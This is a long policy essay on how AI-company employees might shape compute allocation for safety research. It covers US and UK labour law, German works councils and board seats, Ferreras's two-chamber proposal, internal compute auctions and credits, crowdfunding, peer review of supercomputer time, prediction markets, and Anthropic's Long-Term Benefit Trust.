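In the United States, a union that wins a majority in a secret ballot can require the employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) is the main reason this duty seldom covers investment. First National Maintenance used about 35 workers to clean a Brooklyn nursing home and was losing money on the contract. When the home didn't raise its weekly fee from $250 back to $500, the company ended the contract and gave the workers three days' notice. They had voted for a union four months earlier, but the company refused to discuss the decision with it.

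The justices looked at how directly a decision concerns employment. Advertising, product design and financing affect it only indirectly, so employers can decide them alone. Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment, so employers have to bargain over them. Ending the cleaning contract fell in between, because it eliminated 35 jobs but the company did it purely for financial reasons. In such cases the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. It decided that the burden of bargaining over a closure outweighed the benefit, but the company still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

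Dividing compute between research and products looks most like choosing a product design. Executives could also use the Court's reasoning about management's need for speed, flexibility and secrecy, including its warning about "inadvertent leaks" from unions that receive confidential information. The ruling also affects what a union can find out, because an employer that has to bargain over a problem must give the union the information needed to understand it. If the duty to bargain doesn't cover compute, a union has no general right to see the compute accounts.

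A union can still raise the subject. The two sides may discuss anything legal and write the result into an enforceable contract, but neither may insist on an optional subject to the point of deadlock. A union at OpenAI could therefore win a minimum share of compute for safety research if the company was willing to discuss it.

Automation may give unions a better opening, because the Court expressly declined to decide whether employers must bargain over it. At a developer whose agents do much of the research, replacing researchers with agents is partly a decision about compute, since the agents run on chips the company could use for something else. A union with a right to bargain over automation could reasonably ask how much compute the agents use and for what.

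### Company-run research councils

Executives who wanted staff advice on compute might set up an elected council, but the National Labor Relations Act makes this harder because it bars employers from dominating or financially supporting a labour organisation. The NLRB's *Interfering with or dominating a union (Section 8(a)(2))* gives the example of a "company union", which employers once used to keep real unions out.

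The definition of a labour organisation includes any employee committee that exists even partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. In its 1992 *Electromation* decision, the NLRB applied this definition to "action committees" that a company had set up with some of its employees, and ruled against the company. According to the law firm Venable (1995), a federal appeals court explained in a case about a hospital's nurses' organisation that "dealing with" means the committee makes proposals on matters affecting employment and management considers them.

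A company-run council that only advises on how to divide chips among projects is probably lawful, for much the same reason that the company doesn't have to bargain over the chips. But a council that cared about safety would, within months, also raise workloads on the safety team and protection for staff who speak to outside evaluators. Making proposals on either matter would probably turn it into a labour organisation, and the company would then have to stop running and funding it.

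Executives could avoid this by letting the council make decisions instead of giving advice, because it would then have nothing to propose to management. But the company could then argue, as Yeshiva University successfully did about its professors, that the council's members are managers and have no protected right to unionize. It is legally safer for employees to set up and fund the council themselves.

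### Scott Alexander's case for employee organisations

Scott Alexander argued on the blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that safety-minded researchers who stay at AI companies should organise, but not necessarily in an official union, which has less freedom to campaign on causes unrelated to the workplace. He says that two employees with a sign are enough for concerted activity, and that they could call themselves the "OpenAI Research Council" if "union" sounds too hostile. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps people who want to organise.

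Alexander relies more on top AI researchers being hard to replace than on the law. Starbucks can replace striking baristas, so baristas need legal protection, but he expects an AI company to negotiate with a dozen top researchers who threaten to walk out, whatever the law requires. Employees may also strike over safety issues unrelated to working conditions, losing only their protection against dismissal. He urges employees to act soon, because AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027.

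OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows the risk of relying too much on researchers' scarcity for leverage. The company did not back down despite the bad publicity. Losing a dozen researchers might have put more pressure on it, though, and a union might have made it more careful about its evidence, which is one of Alexander's arguments for unionizing.

Alexander wants the organisations to demand transparency about compute allocation, a deadline for hiring evaluators with employee-level access, and fair treatment in disciplinary cases. His most original argument is for employees who already trust their executives. Companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them, so a staff body that would investigate and protest a broken promise would help honest executives. When senators asked OpenAI about its 20% pledge in 2024, the company's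 assurance that it was keeping its word would have been more credible if a staff body that had seen the quarterly figures had agreed.

Those figures are hard to get because US law gives an informal staff group no right to them. The company could share them voluntarily, or members who run the scheduling software could pass them on and risk being fired for leaking.

The table shows how the US rules apply to the kinds of demand such a group might make. The answers are rough because few courts have considered anything similar.

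| Demand | Protection for employees who press it together | Duty to bargain with a majority union |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workloads on the safety team | Strong | Yes |
| Terms for researchers whom agents replace | Strong | Yes for the effects, unsettled for the decision itself |
| Publishing safety research's share of compute | Doubtful, better if tied to the team's own work | No, optional |
| A minimum share of compute for safety research | Doubtful, better if tied to the team's own work | No, optional |
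| Refusing to build a certain type of model | Weak | No, optional |

Alexander suggests strengthening the weaker demands by arguing that AI that improves itself would automate the researchers' own jobs. This makes it a workplace issue and might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. He accepts that the broader argument that the end of the world would harm working conditions probably wouldn't persuade a court.

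### Deals between the staff of competing companies

Alexander also wants employee organisations to coordinate across rival companies, which executives can't easily do themselves. If the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to build a certain kind of model, they would risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In his example, OpenAI orders its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The researchers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, the two groups can refuse together, and neither company has to worry that the other will build it first.

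Congress exempted union activity from antitrust law in 1914 and 1932. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside the labour movement. Staff who made such a pact without their executives would seem to meet the second condition, but would have more trouble with the first because they would be acting mainly to protect the public.

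The pact would be at much greater legal risk if executives encouraged it. In *Allen Bradley* (1945), the Court denied the exemption to a New York electricians' union that had joined local manufacturers and contractors in keeping outside equipment off the market. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it held that a union can't agree with one group of employers to impose the same terms on their competitors. A contract in which OpenAI accepted a limit on condition that the union won the same limit at Anthropic would come very close to such an agreement. Since the heads of both companies publicly backed a slowdown in September, a plaintiff could easily suggest that they were behind the pact.

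Alexander concedes that the example may be only borderline legal, especially if it looks like a tacit deal between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. He would still like to see employees try, because a court case might last longer than the time left before AI reaches human level, and he expects any penalty to be weak. His view of the penalty is optimistic, since private antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The pact would also leave Meta and DeepSeek free to build the design, though Alexander hopes it could give the industry or governments a standard to adopt.

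A joint demand that both companies publish the share of compute they use for safety would be much safer, because it wouldn't stop anyone from building anything. It would also let employees at each company check their managers' claims about what the other company does.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The most advanced attempt to unionize a leading AI developer is at Google DeepMind in London, where the company does much of its research.

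In early May 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union. Only union members voted, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. The CWU and another union, Unite, applied jointly for recognition on behalf of about 1,000 people.

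On 19 May Google turned down the request but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that this started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, and that the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks failed. The committee can order a company to recognise a union. By 1 December the employees were preparing to vote in a ballot covering about 1,200 staff.

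Since 6 April, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Before then it also needed the support of 40% of everyone in the group, which would have been 480 of the 1,200. Now, if only 500 people vote, 251 votes are enough.

The outcome is still hard to predict. In November the British staff of Rockstar Games, who had the same legal right, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognition on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr, *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*, 2026). Other technology unions are gaining access to employees without a ballot. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reported an agreement that lets the Prospect union speak to Google's employees across the UK. It covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News'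 *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*.

The organisers' main concern is military work. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to Google's 2025 decision to drop its commitments not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The employees want an independent ethics oversight body and a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds, but their published demands do not cover compute.

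Union recognition alone would not get DeepMind staff an ethics body. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions applied to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind also argues this. DeepMind would have to agree voluntarily to anything more, as an American employer would.

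Another British rule may be more useful to people who want to know about compute. Under 2004 regulations, employees of a company with at least 50 staff can request a formal arrangement to inform and consult them. The request needs the support of 2% of the staff and at least 15 people, so 24 people could start the process in a company of 1,200. If the two sides can't agree on terms, default rules require the company to tell elected representatives about the recent and probable development of its activities and its economic situation. But the company can withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm it, and a request is less likely to succeed if the company already has an arrangement with staff representatives.

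The employees have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering the idea. A research strike would immediately move effort away from capabilities research without any executive's consent, and strikers could continue safety work. In Britain, the law protects a strike only if it mainly concerns matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. It does not protect strikes in support of workers at another employer, which rules out the British version of Alexander's pact.

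### What German employees can learn about investment

German law comes closest to letting employees see how a company divides its resources. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, and in companies with more than 100, the council appoints an economic committee of three to seven members. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform this committee fully and in good time about the company's economic affairs, including its finances and its production and investment programme, and must supply the relevant documents.

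Before a German AI developer signed a contract to rent chips, committee members could therefore ask how many it planned to rent, what they would cost and what they were for, but they could not vote on the contract. The works council could propose changes to the investment programme to protect jobs. The employer would have to discuss these proposals and, in a workplace with more than 100 staff, give written reasons for refusing them, but it would have no such duty for proposals unrelated to jobs.

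The works council has a vote on some narrower matters, such as working hours and technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The vote on monitoring could matter a great deal for compute, because Dean and Larsen's log of every job on a company's chips records which user started it. A German employer would therefore probably need the council's agreement to introduce such a log, and the council could agree on condition that it received the total compute for each use.

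Employers may withhold anything from the committee that would endanger trade secrets. That would probably cover a breakdown by project, but probably not a single total for safety research. Companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific aims don't need an economic committee, and a research subsidiary might try to claim this exemption. The largest gap in what the committee can learn arises when executives in San Francisco divide the compute, because the managers of a German subsidiary may then know little more than the committee does.

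German employees also sit on supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee executives. They elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. The shareholders' representatives choose the chair, who can break ties, so they can still win every vote. Supervisory boards don't set quarterly budgets, but they can require major transactions to have their approval. At an AI developer with such a board, employees would have the most influence over long-term supply contracts like Anthropic's, which are also the hardest decisions to reverse.

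### Ferreras's second chamber

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) proposes that AI companies have two chambers, one representing those who invest capital and one representing those who invest labour. The chambers would jointly elect top management, and each could veto the main strategic decisions. Ferreras compares a company run by shareholders alone to a Britain ruled by the House of Lords without a House of Commons.

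Ferreras argues that employees need a share in company decisions more in AI than in most industries, because AI companies keep changing what their products do and what they are for. Regulators could set safety rules for cars because a car is a clearly defined product with a known use. AI regulators know much less than the companies and learn it later, so they either regulate badly or depend on the industry for advice. Employees already have the knowledge regulators lack and are present when executives make each decision. Ferreras considers whistleblower protection insufficient because it gives employees no share in those decisions.

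For compute, a veto over the whole budget is far more powerful than the veto over single cuts discussed earlier. The labour chamber could reject any budget that lacked a minimum share for safety research, but the capital chamber could also reject any budget that included one. Ferreras's short essay doesn't set out what would happen in such a deadlock. If last year's shares stayed in force, whichever side preferred them could keep them by refusing to agree to a new budget. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing several-fold a year in 2026, and at that pace a frozen budget would also leave it unclear who could use the new chips.

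The public benefit corporations behind Claude and ChatGPT have a wider legal purpose than maximising shareholder value, so their directors could already give safety research more compute and defend the decision. Ferreras is therefore too pessimistic about what directors may now do when she writes that management's only stated duty is to maximise shareholder value. But nobody has the power to make these directors favour safety research. A labour chamber would have that power, but would use it for safety only if most employees wanted it to.

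### Evidence from Germany and Finland

No leading AI developer has board members elected by its employees, so the evidence on employee board seats comes from other companies. The main worry is that owners will invest less if employees can claim more of the profits once the machines are in place. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

A German reform allowed economists to test the effects of employee board seats. Until 1994 nearly all stock corporations had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to employees. Parliament then abolished this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while those registered before August 1994 had to keep the seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded before and after the change. They used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect,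 to check that any differences weren't just due to the companies' age. They found that employee seats had no effect on wages or labour's share of income and, if anything, increased the companies' capital stock.

Evidence from Finland is similar. From 1991, employees of companies with at least 150 staff had a right to representation on the board or on an advisory body. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, in *Voice at Work* (2021), compared changes in companies the law covered with changes in those it didn't. Productivity, survival and capital per worker rose slightly, while the quit rate did not change. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mainly passed information between staff and managers and gained little bargaining power.

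An older study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) is less favourable. It found that large German companies in which employees held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those in which they held a third. But employees get half the seats only in companies with more than 2,000 staff, which differ from smaller companies in other ways that investors care about. The 1994 reform is a better test because the date of registration decided which companies kept employee seats. It provides little evidence on equal representation, though, which is closer to what Ferreras wants.

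Research on works councils leads to similar conclusions. In *Do Works Councils Inhibit Investment?* (2007), John Addison and colleagues found no sign that German workplaces invested less after gaining a council or more after losing one. Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the research on codetermination as a whole in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found zero or small positive effects for both workers and companies. One explanation they give is that existing laws grant workers little real authority.

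These results should reassure investors in AI developers more than they reassure safety researchers. The studies measured wages, investment and productivity, but not harm to people outside the company, which is the main reason to give more people a say over compute. For an AI developer, more capital means more chips, so if employee directors behaved as they seem to have done in Germany, they would not slow the growth of total compute and might speed it up.

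AI developers also differ from these companies in ways that make any prediction uncertain. A German corporation with 300 employees spends much of its money on wages, so its employees' representatives care most about wages and jobs. An AI developer spends far more on compute than on wages, and its researchers can already demand very high pay by threatening to leave. Board seats would add little to their power over pay but might help them learn more about the company, since even a representative whom the owners can always outvote gets the board's papers. The Finnish finding about information therefore probably carries over best, though researchers would learn less if their representative had to keep the figures confidential.

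### Employees who own shares

Employees of AI developers usually receive part of their pay in shares, so a slowdown that lowers the company's value costs them money. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in shares, which make up 90% of their wealth. If moving some compute to safety research lowered the share price by 1%, the researcher would lose $100,000. If a one-year pause lowered it by 30%, they would lose $3 million, or 27% of their wealth. An outside investor with 1% of their savings in the company would lose 0.3% of their savings from the same fall.

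An elected staff chamber might therefore support a larger share of resources for safety more readily than a long pause. A pause might not lower the company's share price, though, and Anthropic's did not fall when its training delay made headlines.

Earlier research suggests that employee shareholders can be more cautious than other owners. *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) found that listed American companies in which employees held a significant block of votes took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than other companies. The study doesn't show that employee ownership caused these differences. Most of those employees also had more to lose from losing their jobs than from a fall in the value of their shares, whereas employees of leading AI developers often have more to lose from a fall in the value of their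 shares. The study's findings also concern caution about business risks, which may have little to do with risks to the public.

OpenAI's employees used their power against the directors who were supposed to act for the public. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They were also waiting for a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, but money wasn't necessarily their main motive. The board had barely explained its decision, and many employees trusted Altman. A labour chamber elected that week under Ferreras's plan would almost certainly have voted to bring him back.

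Attitudes have shifted since then, as the response to Pacing the Frontier showed. But signing a petition doesn't carry the financial risk of a vote to slow down, which might cost an employee millions. Those who sign petitions about risk are also not a random sample of staff. A company-wide council would include salespeople and product engineers, who need compute to serve customers, and a small safety team could lose every vote on it. Employees who want a council to protect safety research would do better to reserve some seats for safety teams and establish a right to see compute figures that doesn't depend on a majority vote.

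## Letting staff or peers assign part of the budget

A small safety team with a seat on a council would still have to win votes to get chips. Some organisations have instead let staff or outside experts assign part of the budget. Executives set the size of that part, and the staff or experts decide how to use it. Google has tried this with chips and working hours, IBM with money, and US public laboratories with supercomputer time. None of these schemes aimed to protect safety research, so they show how well the methods work but not whether staff would use them for safety.

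### Google's auctions

Around 2009 Google tested whether engineering teams could bid for computing capacity instead of receiving fixed quotas. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six experimental auctions held over several months. In a typical auction, about 100 bidders competed for processors, memory and disk space.

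Google gave each team an allowance of "budget dollars" and set a starting price for every resource in every cluster:

starting price = cost of the resource × a weight for how busy the cluster is

The weight was above 1 in crowded clusters and at or below 1 in clusters with spare capacity. Each team then listed the bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of machines in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. Teams could also offer capacity for sale.

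A program then ran the auction. At the current prices, it picked each team's cheapest acceptable bundle and dropped any team that could not afford one. If the remaining teams wanted more of a resource than was available, the program raised that resource's price and tried again, stopping when there were no shortages. All winners paid the same unit price for each resource, and each team got a whole bundle or nothing.

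Many teams moved to emptier clusters, while others paid a large premium to avoid rebuilding their software. Bidders learned quickly, and the median gap between a winner's bid and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1% over the last three auctions. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google redesigned its internal budgeting partly to discourage hoarding.

The paper leaves out how Google set the starting allowances, which matter most to anyone who wants a different split. Suppose a company auctions 100 chips among three teams, each willing to spend its whole allowance. The price starts at 3 and rises by 1 each round.

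| Team | Chips wanted | Allowance A | Result at final price of 5 | Allowance B | Result at final price of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 60 | 600 | Wins, pays 300 | 480 | Wins, pays 420 |
| Image models | 40 | 240 | Wins, pays 200 | 240 | Loses, would need 280 |
| Safety | 40 | 160 | Loses, would need 200 | 280 | Wins, pays 280 |

Under allowance A, all three teams can pay a price of 4, but together they want 140 chips. At a price of 5, the safety team drops out and the other two want exactly 100. Under allowance B, executives have moved 120 budget dollars from language models to safety, and the image team drops out instead. The projects and rules are the same in both auctions, so executives decide who wins by setting the allowances, and the auction only determines the price.

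Saving lets a team with a small allowance win chips occasionally instead of never. If the safety team under allowance A keeps its 160 and receives another 160 for the next auction, it has 320. The language team has 900 and the image team has 280, including what they saved. The price rises to 8, the image team drops out and the safety team wins. If all three teams keep saving, the safety team wins again in the fifth auction.

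An auction would still help employees who want more safety research, because it would replace many private refusals with one allowance per team that everyone can see and argue about.

### One credit for each researcher

Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs until 2023, gave individual researchers credits to spend on compute. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, told Patel in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* that every researcher had one credit and that people could pool their credits. He compared the system to a universal basic income. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that prices rose and fell with demand, and that some researchers ran bigger experiments by borrowing credits from teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

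David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before helping to lead Brain, blames this system for Google's failure to build a model like GPT-3 first. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to work. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he would "somewhat agree". But his own complaint, in a one-page memo, was that Google had scattered its chips and its best people across separate projects at Brain, elsewhere in Google Research and at DeepMind. The credit market can explain only the scattering within Brain. The memo led to Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

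Shazeer sees an advantage in the old system that Luan leaves out, which is that researchers spending personal credits have a reason to admit that an idea has failed and try another. When managers hand out chips, hundreds of groups tell them that their work is going well and deserves more. Shazeer wants Google to combine the two methods, because central allocation has also made people collaborate more and duplicate less work.

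Former Google researchers described the drawbacks of central allocation to the Los Angeles Times. Andrew Dai noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game, concluded that Google would not give the problem enough chips, and left to found a company. He said that researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini. Google replied that it has a rigorous process that balances customers' needs with long-term research. Several of the critics now run start-ups and benefit from the idea that good researchers have to leave, but their account resembles what OpenAI researchers told the Financial Times. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that even Shazeer, a star at Google, had one team's compute cut in favour of another project and left for OpenAI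 shortly afterwards.

Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one training run, and some researchers abandoned theirs. Staff control over a pool of compute is of little use if executives can take the chips back whenever they need them for other work.

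Personal credits could pay for many small experiments. If a developer with a compute bill of $40 billion a year split 1% of it equally among 2,000 researchers, each would have $200,000 a year, enough for eleven $18,000 experiments like Anthropic's on weak supervision. A $20 million training run would take a year's credits from 100 researchers, so Luan's objection would still apply to large projects.

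### What happens without a price

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes what went wrong when staff could claim chips without giving anything up in return. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a nonprofit that builds open models, has thousands of chips and about 150 researchers, who want two to three times as many chips as there are. The institute used to run jobs by priority level. Eventually every scheduled job had the highest priority, and jobs at lower levels got no time. Researchers also "squatted" on chips by running empty jobs, so they would have somewhere to fix problems quickly.

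Ai2 first gave important projects their own chips, which sat idle whenever those projects had nothing ready to run. It now gives each project a share of chip time. Managers set the shares in advance, based on the impact they expect from each project, and divide them further among the projects and researchers they are responsible for. Staff can no longer push their own jobs forward, but they can see the budget and dispute it. The earlier system failed because people could claim scarce chips without giving anything up, so its failure isn't evidence against credits that run out when people spend them.

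### IBM's fund and Google's 20% time

Employee crowdfunding gives staff money to allocate instead of chips. *Enterprise crowdfunding* (2014) describes the usual rules. Employees post proposals on an internal website, each with a funding target, and the company gives every employee a small budget to spend only on colleagues' proposals. A project that reaches its target is funded and goes ahead, and managers can neither approve nor veto it. Without crowdfunding, managers often approve a project but assign it no resources, which innovation researchers call a "hollow go decision". This nearly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

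IBM ran its first trial in 2012. *IBM Uses Internal Kickstarters To Pick Projects*, a Slashdot post by alphadogg, reports that 500 employees of the company's Watson Research Center each got $100 to invest. The whole fund was therefore about $50,000, less than the price of three of Anthropic's weak-supervision experiments. Muller, Geyer and colleagues, who ran the trial, put the number of employees at 511 in *Grassroots Innovation and Collaboration through Enterprise Crowdfunding* (2021). They found that participation was high, departments cooperated extensively, and proposals served both personal and company needs. In an example from Fortune's *How IBM bypasses bureaucratic purgatory* (2013), a project manager wanted to build a web application that any IBM employee could use.

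IBM was preparing a fourth round within about a year. In an interview republished by UKCFA, the British crowdfunding association, Muller said the experiments might also improve morale. *Crowdfunding in the Enterprise and on the Internet*, by Vaish, Muller and colleagues, compared IBM's users with those of public websites and found that the employees put more weight on working together and on social ties. All this evidence comes from people at IBM who designed the scheme, and none of it shows that the chosen projects were better than those managers would have picked.

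KLU's *Innovation Management Study* quotes Raasch, a professor at the German business university, as saying that managers do not need a veto because staff nearly always choose projects that benefit the company. Employees funded child care during the school holidays, for example, but no beer gardens. Raasch's team did find difficulties with rejected ideas and with keeping projects going once the money had run out.

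Crowdfunding lets a safety team direct some money to safety even when most employees disagree, which a majority vote does not. Ten safety researchers among a thousand employees would lose every majority vote, but if everyone has an equal budget, the ten can always spend 1% of the fund on safety. To get more, they have to persuade colleagues to contribute. Safety would probably get somewhat more than 1%, since some colleagues share the team's worries. But there is no reason to expect the majority to spend its money on safety, and researchers who want a better model could fund that instead.

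Google's 20% time gives staff control over their hours. The founders wrote in their 2004 letter to investors that they encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit Google. Employees used this time to develop Google News, among other products. Actual use seems to have been much lower than 20%. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, put it at about 10% in a 2015 book, and Marissa Mayer, an early employee who became chief executive of Yahoo, called it "120% time" because people did it on top of their normal jobs. AI researchers given free time but no compute can read, write code and plan, but can rarely test anything, so a developer that wanted to copy the rule would have to provide compute along with the time.

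### Peer review of supercomputer time

The largest experiment in letting peers assign computing power is INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that assigns up to 60% of the time on the department's most powerful supercomputers, at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The rest goes through other programmes, including a share that the computing centres' directors assign. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to INCITE, and they generally pay nothing if they publish their results.

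INCITE invites proposals once a year. Staff at the computing centres judge whether the applicants' software can make good use of such a large machine, and panels of outside scientists then judge the research. A committee of managers from the two centres combines the results and awards computing time for one to three years. Researchers regularly request far more time than is available, in some years about three times as much.

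Peer review takes applicants and reviewers a lot of work, so the reliability of its rankings matters. The best evidence concerns research grants, not computer time. In 1981 the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published a study in which new reviewers judged 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already assessed. The new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. In 2011 Graves, Barnett and Clarke used the scores that Australian panels had given 2,705 health proposals to simulate different panels. Only 9% of the proposals won funding every time, 61% never did, and the outcome for the remaining 29% depended on who was on the panel.

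Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in 2018, when 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were ranking work that was already good. Reviewers do better across a much wider range. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants in 2015 and found that projects with clearly better scores later received more citations.

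Reviewers can therefore recognise weak proposals fairly well but have trouble choosing among good ones. Some funders now draw lots among proposals of similar quality, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some of its grants since 2013. Some observatories reduce the need for separate reviewers by asking applicants for telescope time to assess a few competing proposals. An AI company could combine these methods by having colleagues remove the weak projects and then allocating chips among the rest by lottery. A safety team would at least have the same odds as other teams, and managers could not quietly refuse it every time.

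### Betting markets as advice

In a corporate prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. A contract might pay one token if it does, so a price of 0.7 tokens means that traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. Budget holders can look at the price but are free to ignore it.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm, which a 2013 version of the paper identifies as Koch Industries. At all three, the markets beat the company's own expert forecasts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%. This measure squares each miss before averaging, so a 25% reduction makes the typical miss only about 13% smaller. If an expert were usually off by 10 points, the market would be off by about 8.7, which is a useful but modest improvement.

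Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially among new employees and on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike, so prices reflected fewer independent opinions than there were traders. Experienced traders bet against these errors, and the markets improved over time. Companies have still found such markets hard to sustain, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record at Google and many other firms as mixed.

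Managers could use a prediction market to help allocate compute. Suppose a safety team is building a tool to detect deception in models, and employees trade two contracts on whether the tool will pass a set test by June. One contract counts only if the team gets extra chips, the other only if it doesn't, and the company refunds all bets on the contract that doesn't apply. Prices of 0.60 and 0.45 would suggest that the chips raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points. Some of that gap may not be due to the chips, though, because traders may expect managers to give chips to teams that are doing well anyway.

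Betting works for questions with a clear answer within months. Bets on the benefits of much safety research, such as a disaster that never happens, could never be settled. An AI company's staff also have more reason than Google's to be optimistic, since many of them own shares worth millions.

### A reserve inside an AI company

Peer review with a lottery would suit a reserve for large safety projects, because it can handle large requests and doesn't depend on the number of safety researchers. Personal credits would suit small exploratory experiments, which use too little compute to justify the effort of a full review. An auction adds little when the purpose of the reserve is fixed in advance, and a prediction market should be used only for advice.

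The reserve needs a rule about what its chips may be used for, whoever assigns them. Google Brain's credits mostly went to work that made models more capable, and staff at an AI company could easily use theirs the same way. Reviewers would have to settle disputes about research that serves both safety and capabilities, which also arise whenever a company counts its safety compute.

Executives would worry that reserved chips would sit idle. In *No Idle GPUs*, Runway, a company that trains video models, describes a system in which each team has a reserved quota, other teams can borrow whatever it isn't using, and the scheduling software takes the chips back when the owner needs them. The share of Runway's chips in use rose by more than 20 percentage points while teams kept their guaranteed capacity. A safety reserve run this way would take from other teams only the chips that safety researchers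 were using.

Secrecy would be harder to get around. INCITE's outside reviewers read full proposals, and most users publish what they find, but a developer's proposals would reveal which ideas it thinks will work. Google Brain could let researchers see each other's large jobs because it worked much like a university department. Many AI companies now keep staff from knowing about projects outside their own teams. Even a price can leak information, since every researcher could infer from a sudden jump that a big training run had started. Once a company's shares trade publicly, a betting market on its next model would create information that investors would pay for.

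These problems are smaller for safety projects, which companies already publish more freely. Reviewers could come from other safety teams and from evaluators who already work inside the company, such as METR's staff at Anthropic. METR would then have to avoid assessing any project it had helped choose. Other staff could see the total awarded, the number of refusals and the reasons, but not the technical details.

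No leading developer has said publicly that its staff or outside reviewers control a reserve of compute for safety research. Google's pool for individual researchers is the closest known example, but it has no safety purpose and no guaranteed size.

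## Trusts, outside panels and shareholder proposals

Outsiders who want to change how a developer divides its compute can also try to influence the people who oversee its executives. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a separate body chooses most or all of the directors. Other technology companies have appointed outside panels to advise them, and shareholders of a listed company can put requests to a vote. There is no public record of any such body, panel or vote setting an AI developer's compute budget.

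### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harm it causes them, but the general public can't. It therefore gave a special class of stock, Class T, to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The stock pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

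Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic, sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust was to start by filling one of five board seats and work up to three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now fills four of seven. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had promised a majority by September 2027.

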